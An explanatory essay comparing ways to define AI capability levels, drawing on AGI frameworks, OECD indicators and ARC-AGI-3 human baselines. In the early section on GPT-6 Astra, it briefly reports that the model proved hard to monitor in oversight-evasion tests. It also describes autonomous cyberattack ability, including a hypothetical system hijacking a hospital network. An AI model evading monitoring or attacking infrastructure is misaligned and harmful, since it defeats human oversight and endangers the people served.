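# Defining AI Capability Levels: Functional Abilities or Comparison with Human Cognition

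## What is an AI capability level, and what are the two ways to define one?

An AI capability level is a named degree of what an artificial intelligence system can do. Researchers use levels to report progress, forecasters use them to predict when future systems will arrive, and companies and governments use them to decide when a safety rule takes effect. There are two main ways to define one. A human-comparison definition specifies how well a system must perform relative to people, such as reasoning better than the median adult or preparing accounts better than nine in ten accountants. A functional definition specifies a concrete result the system must be able to achieve under stated conditions, such as keeping a power station running for a month with no staff on site.

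In September 2026, one model received both kinds of label. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that commonly means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. He left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI had also placed Astra at the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach it, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The cybersecurity finding led OpenAI to slow the release for more safety testing and to limit the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

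"Critical" is the level here. Its threshold is, roughly, the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An indicator is a test result used as evidence that a system does or does not meet the threshold, such as a model breaking into a practice network in eight out of ten attempts. Because the threshold concerns real networks with people defending them, the testers still have to infer from that result how the model would perform on real networks, and they could overestimate or underestimate it.

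### Capability, propensity and risk

A system's capabilities are what it can do, while its propensities are what it tends to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes among a system's propensities its willingness to take risks, its alignment with human values and the way it deals with people. Two models may be equally able to break into a network, but one refuses every request to do so while the other complies. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm, and it depends on the system's capabilities and propensities, who can use it, and how good the defences are.

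At Astra's launch, OpenAI addressed capability, propensity and risk. The "critical" rating concerned capability. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at the company, addressed propensity, telling reporters that her colleagues had taken care to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended". Limiting the cyber abilities to trusted testers lowers the risk without changing the model's abilities or tendencies. Fried reported that OpenAI also acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than it would like in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, which makes any claim about its propensities harder to check. A capability level covers only capability, so a reader who takes "level 4" to mean "dangerous" is also making assumptions about propensity and risk.

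A capability level can describe either a model or a system. A model is the trained network. A system, which is what people use, is the model plus a harness, the software that supplies instructions, memory and tools and lets it act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how the pieces fit together and partly because a score for the bare model would be a poor guide to the product. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, and compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If the system can go online, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web searching. They write that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

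"Agent" is now the usual name for a model that acts through tools, but developers define it differently, so the term doesn't specify what to test. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), OpenAI defines agents by their independence in completing tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them by the model's control over its own processes and tool use.

### One system described twice

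Imagine that psychologists test an AI system called Heron on the ten mental faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose, which include perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They compare its scores with those of a large sample of adults. Heron scores above the median on nine faculties but at the 30th percentile on social cognition. If "human-level" means at or above the median on every faculty, Heron is below human level.

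Security engineers then give Heron a network connection and a week, and it takes over the control systems of a well-defended hospital without help. Heron is at or near the top level of a functional definition written for cyberattacks.

Suppose Heron's developers train it until its social cognition reaches the 60th percentile. Heron then becomes human-level, but what it can do to a hospital doesn't change. If they instead leave its training alone and remove the tool that lets it run code, it can no longer attack anything, but most of its scores on puzzles and memory tests stay the same. Comparing Heron with the median adult wouldn't reveal the danger to the hospital in any case, because the median adult can't break into a hospital network. The functional description is limited too, because someone who knows only that Heron can break into a hospital network can't tell whether it could teach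 a class or learn a new trade.

Burnell and colleagues favour comparison with human cognition, but they also call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the actual work its users will give it. They concede that researchers have not yet shown how each cognitive faculty relates to real-world performance.

### Where AGI and ASI came from

Comparison with humans is the older of the two ways to define a capability level. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a game, because answering it from the common use of the words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would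 be wrong as often as before.

An obvious objection to Turing's imitation game is that a machine might fail it by doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. That reply doesn't cover machines that fail, so failing is little evidence that a machine can't think. In one of Turing's sample answers, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that added correctly and at once would be easy to identify as a machine.

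Passing the Turing test has also turned out to prove less than Turing hoped. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) observe that modern language models pass some versions of the test, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Like Turing, they focus on what a machine can do rather than what goes on inside it.

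The first known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud (1997) used it to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. He cared about their ability to replace people. Such systems could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, and a military that had them could act without human delay or reluctance. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud doubted that AI would pass through a human-level stage, and expected it to develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

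A few years later Shane Legg, an AI researcher who knew nothing of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same phrase. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. The book described AGI, without reference to people, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones unknown when they were created. Morris and colleagues attribute to Legg and Goertzel a description that does refer to people, in which AGI is a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

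Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system far more capable than people across nearly all tasks. In an early and still typical definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. He did not specify what it would run on.

AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are now sometimes treated as the same thing, as in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people who talk about AGI now mean ASI or something about consciousness. Generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general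 but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, based on generality alone. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, still doesn't use the term for systems that need to take in the whole internet before they can reason. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

### Levels borrowed from cars

The idea of numbered levels came to AI from driving. In January 2014 SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, issued a scale of six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard, bases the levels on "functional aspects of technology": who steers, who watches the road, and who takes over when something goes wrong. The division between Levels 2 and 3 matters most, and it makes a good threshold because the person's job changes there.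 A person still watches the road at Level 2, but at Level 3 the car does the whole driving task and the person only has to respond to a request to step in.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the role that the design gives to the driver and to the system, whatever either does in practice, so the levels do not rank cars by how well they drive. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver.

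Morris and colleagues cited this scale for cars as a precedent because it had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress. They kept the idea of ordered levels but not the functional definitions, and instead rank AI systems mainly by the share of skilled adults each system outperforms.

### Hybrid definitions and three uses

Most definitions combine functional criteria with comparisons to humans. The driving scale is mainly functional, but its top level, Level 5, requires a car to cope with all the conditions "that can be managed by a human driver". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a functional test in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million in a few months. He called it the "Modern Turing Test", after a test of whether a machine can pass for a human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's,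 but suggested testing for them with concrete jobs, such as working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The best-known hybrid is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares systems with humans, specifies the kind of work they must do, and requires them to do it with little supervision. Morris and colleagues like that it ignores inner mechanisms and uses economic value as a yardstick. However, they note that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear economic value. The definition may also require a system to be deployed already, in which case a capable system that was legally barred from deployment would not count as AGI. They also find it unclear whether physical work counts, though they think OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 suggests that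 it does not.

A system can meet one part of a hybrid definition while it remains unclear whether it meets the others. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, tied OpenAI's claim for Astra to the Charter's wording. In the launch demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. These tasks are relevant to autonomy and work, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most work, which is the harder part of the Charter's definition to show.

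Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and noted that none of OpenAI's contracts depended on it any longer, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's own documents had also been moving away from a defined term. The Charter defines "AGI" and uses it twelve times, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses it twice without defining it.

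Part of the trouble is that people want to use a level in three different ways: as a measure of progress, as something to forecast, and as a trigger for rules. One commitment in OpenAI's Charter involves all three. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". AGI is therefore the goal that progress is measured against, the event whose probability is estimated, and the basis for an obligation.

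A definition that suits one of these jobs can be wrong for another. Measuring progress takes a scale that covers many abilities and is fine enough to show slight improvements. A forecaster needs an event that strangers can agree, years later, either happened or didn't. A rule needs a threshold that is close to the harm and that an inspector can check before release. Scores on ten faculties would track Heron's progress well, but a rule that applied only once all ten reached the median would not have kept Heron out of the hospital. A threshold for cyberattacks would have covered Heron, but it would be nearly useless for forecasting when machines will match people across the full range of abilities.

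## How is a level defined by comparison with human cognition?

A definition based on comparison with humans needs a group of people to compare against, a set of tasks, and a rule for combining many results into one label. Four published frameworks specify these differently. They include largely the same mental abilities, but their rules differ enough that one system can rank near the top of one scale and below human level on another.

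### Percentiles of skilled adults

Levels of AGI (Morris et al., 2023), the earliest of the four, places a system on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The paper's table classes this range as either "narrow" (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or "general" (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

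| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | none | calculator software | human workers hired online for small tasks |
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
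| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5 Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | none; this would be ASI |

Level 2 requires a system to perform at least as well as half of the adults who are skilled at a task, a much higher standard than matching half of all adults. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The reference group therefore changes with the task. It also changes between levels, because Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, so a system moving from Level 1 to Level 2 must meet a higher standard against a different group.

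A system earns a general level when it reaches that level's percentile on most cognitive tasks, so excelling or failing at a few doesn't change its level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most other things, including maths and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging (Level 1) overall.

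Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100%, because individual people can't do everything either. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. Their two tests for whether a system has reached a level can conflict. A critic can show that it hasn't by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has requires the system to pass the majority of a large and growing benchmark. A system that passes 95% of the benchmark but can't remember what someone told it yesterday meets the conditions both for having reached the level and for not having reached it.

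Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, so every rating is an estimate and can be wrong. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but their definition calls for a comparison with people who can draw. They added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

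In his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd notes that a 2025 update of the framework still rated AI as Emerging. He agrees that the models of the time fell short of Competent. He writes that they did coding tasks of several hours at an expert's level, but were worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The models he describes predate GPT-6 Astra.

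The levels do help when people argue about AGI using different definitions. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level (Level 1) to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, the Competent level to Legg's older description, and the Exceptional level (Level 4) to the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still dispute whether it is AGI, because one has Level 1 in mind and the other Level 4.

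Autonomy has its own scale, also from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 5, AI serves in turn as a tool, such as a grammar checker; a consultant that takes on a substantial part of a job when asked; a collaborator on equal terms; an expert that leads while a person guides it; and an agent that works alone. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. For example, a fully self-driving car would be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow system, but a driving instructor might still want a car with no automation.

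### Written steps towards a human ability

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses written descriptions where Morris and colleagues use percentiles. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, cover nine domains, each with a five-level scale written by specialists. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, Levels 2 to 4 mark the main steps of AI development, and a system at Level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The comparison with humans is therefore mainly at Level 5, and the lower levels read much more like functional definitions.

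On the OECD's social interaction scale, for example, a Level 2 system recognises individuals and detects emotion from tone and context. A Level 3 system can handle simple group situations, such as working out whose turn it is at a road junction. A Level 4 system can attract a waiter's attention and decide when to interrupt a group, and a Level 5 system fits into any social setting and adjusts as it goes.

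To be rated at a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability described at that level. Deciding this can take a lot of judgement. For language, the OECD's experts found that the best models of 2024 had many of the abilities listed at Level 3, but reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along. The experts decided that the models met most of the description, though only just, and rated them at Level 3.

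The published ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. Language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory were at Level 3. Social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and critical thinking, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence were at Level 2. Each rating describes the best systems in its domain, so the nine ratings together are not a profile of any single system. Creativity reached Level 3 because of programs like AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while the OECD considered language models typical Level 2 systems. In social interaction, the experts gave Level 2 both to GPT-4o, which has a good memory for conversation but no body, and to Sony's robot dog AIBO, which has little skill at solving social problems.

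The levels don't always match what most people would consider difficulty either. On the problem-solving scale, a system reaches a higher level by handling messier problems. Level 2 covers problems stated in the standard terms of a field such as mathematics or engineering, Level 3 covers problems in everyday language, and Level 4 requires a system to notice for itself that there is a problem to solve in a complicated social setting. The OECD rated logistics planning systems at Level 2 although they are superhuman at planning. By the same reasoning, a system that proved a famous conjecture stated in ordinary mathematical notation would be showing a Level 2 ability.

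The OECD openly acknowledges shortcomings in its scales. All nine ratings fell at Level 2 or 3 partly because the experts put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and those it had still to take at the top. The scales also treat made-up facts inconsistently. On the knowledge scale, the problem is fixed only at Level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of knowledge at Level 3. Because of these shortcomings, the OECD published the indicators in beta form. Its specialists also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out. The OECD has promised to review the agents released in 2025 for the next edition. No revised edition seems to have appeared, so the ratings are now two years old, which is a long time in AI.

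### Ten abilities added together

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human intelligence according to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from psychology. The theory is based on more than a century of giving people mental tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory test tend to do well at another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as scanning a complex picture, below those.

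Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They weight ten broad abilities at 10% each and divide each 10% among narrower skills. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A tester checks whether the AI can do the tasks for each part, such as explaining what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. The tester then adds up the credit, and an AI that totals 100% counts as AGI.

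| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
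| Total | 27% | 57% |

The 30-point gain came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections. Their scores also didn't change for speed or for retrieval, which includes not making things up.

AI Frontiers' follow-up article on the definition, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That is fair as arithmetic, but risky as a measure of how much progress remains. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the percentages to give every area of cognition equal weight. They don't measure how hard each point is to gain, so the last ten points could take a month or a decade. A well-educated adult who lost the ability to form new memories would still score about 90%, but would struggle in almost any job.

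The score for each part of the total is also capped. A model that knows more history than any living person gets 2% for history, the same as an educated adult would. So a system that lacks an ability can't reach 100% by excelling elsewhere. Below 100%, strengths can offset gaps, in that two models with quite different gaps can have the same total.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can check by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The definition therefore doesn't go out of date as a fixed set of questions does, but someone has to do the checking. In August 2026 their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd thought that GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, would score higher with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, since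 some human abilities are hard to write a test for.

There is a similar gap for newer models generally. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public results for GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. Astra scored well in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar puzzle environments, but nobody had directly tested it on several other proposed dimensions. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, also noted that the executives who announced AGI that month had not specified a definition or test.

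### A profile with no total

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose not to use a total score. Their ten faculties overlap heavily with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions (planning, holding back impulses and switching between approaches). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several building blocks.

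*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, includes speed as one of its ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends on hardware and networks as well as thinking, and they recommend measuring it alongside every faculty. They include motor control under generation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it as a matter of the body. Language models take in text directly, which people can't do because they read through their eyes or fingertips. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

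In the first of three testing stages, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, and the questions should be private so that the answers can't have appeared in the system's training data. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but be weak in the faculty they are supposed to test.

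In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This is a lower bar than the "skilled adults" of Levels of AGI, and it is the same for every task. It is difficult to decide who should be in such a sample and how to test them fairly.

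The evaluators then work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This requires one score per faculty, which they can get by simply combining the task results or by using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right and how hard each question is. Burnell and colleagues want the uncertainty reported in either case, because an AI system can give very different answers to the same long task on different attempts.

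They sketch three possible profiles of hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, and they describe it as having significant weaknesses that are likely to cause trouble in some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten and is likely to do well in many real situations. The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample on any of them. Their illustration of the third profile shows a stronger system, one that beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. They explain that the text stops at the 99th percentile because a maximum depends on who happens to be in the sample, which makes it hard to put error bars on.

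The paper does not profile a real system, because good tests did not exist for much of its list of faculties. When it was released, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Lothian (2026), a contest entrant, writes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that the contest's premise is that existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching it to its training data.

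The organisers announced the winners on 1 June. According to nocode.tech, a website about software tools, one of the four grand prizes of $25,000 went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. People online complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The complaints raise the question of how closely the judges looked at the entry, though they don't show that the test is bad. The contest addressed the first stage of the protocol and didn't supply a large, representative sample of adults to take the tests.

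### One weak faculty

Suppose a later version of Heron, the imaginary system that broke into a hospital network, scores at the 99th percentile on nine of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and at the 5th percentile on memory. Its average percentile is (9 × 99 + 5) / 10 = 89.6, which makes it look better than almost nine adults in ten. If it is scored by its weakest faculty instead, it gets 5, which places it below about nineteen adults in twenty.

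There are compromises. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, the general formula is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), which gives Heron about 73. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives about 34. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, 5. The choice of p determines how far strength in one faculty can make up for weakness in another, and it can't be derived from test results.

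Percentiles are awkward to average because they are ranks. The step from the 50th to the 55th percentile is a much smaller difference in ability than the step from the 94th to the 99th. Psychologists often use standard scores instead, which measure distance from the mean in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, Heron has +2.33 on nine faculties and −1.64 on memory. The average is +1.93, which corresponds to the 97th percentile on a single faculty. Few people average that high across all ten, because their abilities are uneven too. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, Heron's average would beat about 199 adults in 200. The same ten test results can therefore put Heron at the 90th, 97th or 99.5th percentile, depending on how they are averaged and what the average is compared with.

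If weakest-link scoring defines "human-level" as above the median on all ten faculties, only one adult in eleven is human-level under the same assumptions. One badly designed test can also easily distort the lowest of the ten scores, and dividing a faculty into finer parts can lower that score but never raise it.

Even so, the weakest faculty is often a better guide than the average to what a system can be trusted to do alone, because real jobs use several faculties together. However well Heron reasons, it can't run a six-month project if it forgets in March what the client agreed to in January, unless its harness gives it notes good enough to stand in for memory. An average is useful for tracking whether AI is getting better overall, but it hides this kind of failure.

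The four frameworks treat Heron differently:

| Framework | Rule | Result for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most tasks must reach the level; no fixed share | Possibly Exceptional, if the tasks that need memory are few; otherwise lower |
| AI Capability Indicators, OECD | Most aspects of a description within each domain; no total across domains | A separate level in each domain, with a low one where memory counts |
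| *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues | Weighted sum with a ceiling on each ability | About 90% if it fails only at storing new information; as low as 70% if it also fails at knowledge and retrieval |
| Cognitive framework, Burnell and colleagues | Ten percentiles, no total; one faculty below the median counts as a significant weakness | Significant weakness |

The range for *A Definition of AGI* assumes that performance at the 99th percentile earns full marks on the other abilities. It arises because memory, as Burnell and colleagues define it, covers at least three of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list (general knowledge, storage and retrieval). Memory therefore makes up a tenth of the average on Burnell and colleagues' list and at least three-tenths on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Even when the items on a list are weighted equally, the way the list divides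 abilities determines how much each ability counts.

### Beyond any individual

At the highest level, an individual person is no longer a sufficient point of comparison. Morris and colleagues define ASI as a general system that outperforms every human, which still means each human individually. A large company or a research field can do things that none of its members could do alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, therefore uses a very large organisation as the reference group.

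One paper defines AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with Competent AGI. It defines ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in all domains of human activity. In its thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and learning available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, at least ten times faster. If the group had 30,000 experts, the ASI would outdo 300,000 working years in one year or less. A single ASI may itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the comparison is between two collectives.

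People become more capable as their tools improve, so comparing an AI with people using whatever tools they have would set a standard that keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then letting it do the work. Fixing the technology at 2010 and the time at ten years rules this out.

Genewein and colleagues intend the definition informally, and place both terms on a continuum based on the Legg-Hutter measure, an average of performance over all computable tasks. Nobody could test humans on all of those tasks to make the comparison. They don't count AlphaFold or AlphaGo as ASIs because each is superhuman in only one domain.

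Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition with no fixed team or date. A system would count as ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence" and set it aside for two reasons. It may be much harder to meet, since a system could beat every team of experts by itself and still do better with an occasional hint from one of them. The name is also easy to misunderstand, because even a system that needed no human thinking would need people to direct it towards results they found useful.

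The rejected version has one practical advantage, because researchers could compare how a system performs on the same problems alone and with experts. They would not have to imagine what 30,000 people would have done with the computers of 2010.

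## What does "human-level" leave unspecified?

"Human-level" could refer to Burnell and colleagues' median adult or to Genewein and colleagues' 30,000 experts, and one system could be far above the first standard and far below the second. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the similar phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. These conditions include the people's tools, time and pay, and the machine's harness. "Human-level" also leaves open which percentile counts as a match.

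Suppose Heron, the imaginary system from earlier, takes a 100-question test on household tax and gets 70 right. The numbers in this table are invented. Each later row changes one thing about the first comparison.

| Comparison | Human score to match | Heron's score | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accountant, one hour, no notes | 66 | 70 | Yes |
| 90th-percentile accountant | 81 | 70 | No |
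| Accountants have their usual software | 88 | 70 | No |
| Accountants have three hours | 74 | 70 | No |
| Accountants get a bonus for a high score | 72 | 70 | No |
| Heron loses its calculator | 66 | 58 | No |
| Questions cover business tax | 61 | 49 | No |

Heron's developers could honestly publish the first row, and a critic could just as honestly publish any of the others.

### How people enter the ARC-AGI-3 score

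The ARC-AGI-3 test illustrates these choices because its makers built human performance into the score and published much of the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small puzzle games played on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the scoring formula. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for the level is

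S = (h / a)²

up to a ceiling of 115%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth carries 5/15, so an AI that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or about 67%. The total is the average over all the games.

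About ten members of the public play each game once. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines h as the median number of actions among only the players who completed the level.

Suppose ten people try a level. Five finish, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, and five give up. The baseline is 40, the median among those who finished. An AI that finishes in 50 actions scores (40/50)² = 64%, but it did better than seven of the ten people, the two slowest finishers and the five who gave up. It is therefore below human level when compared with the median finisher, but above it when compared with the median of all ten players.

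Many players failed to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games they tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of twelve solved another. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, and at least two people solved each one. But it dropped or revised any game that didn't meet this condition, so the 100% was certain in advance.

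OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A forum commenter, momom2, used the paper's graphs and help from Claude to estimate a range of 40% to 80%. Both estimates are rough, and OpenAI benefits from a low one, but they are consistent with the number of people who failed. A model that scored 60% on those games could be better than the average tester and still appear 40 points below "human".

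momom2 calls the foundation's comparison of people with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that it picked a method of analysis for the result it would give. That seems too harsh, since the foundation published its rules, its reasons and the replays of the public games. It squares the ratio so that near-human play stands out from wasteful play, and it uses a median to limit the effect of one lucky run. It had originally used the second-best player. It changed this after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could shut a player out of the shortest route, and the revised rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

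### Who the people were

Ten players is a small sample. If two of the ten solve a game, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who could solve it runs from about 3% to 56%. The baselines for the hardest levels use data from even fewer people, because only players who finish are counted. On the public game that two of twelve people solved, the baseline for the last level comes only from the slower of the two.

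The players came to a testing centre in San Francisco and earned $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation didn't select them for skill, but it also didn't balance the panel to match the population the way Burnell and colleagues would want. The bonus led a few players to race through the session, dropping hard games to try more of the easy ones, and the foundation excluded their results. Among recorded attempts, the median failure lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a lack of patience more than a lack of ability, and better pay might have led more players to finish.

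The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, a serious effort by the standards of AI testing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a similar setup with 407 people for the previous test in the series. ARC Prize believes its newer study is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark, but a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites an independent study that recruited 1,729 crowd-workers online to solve earlier ARC puzzles.

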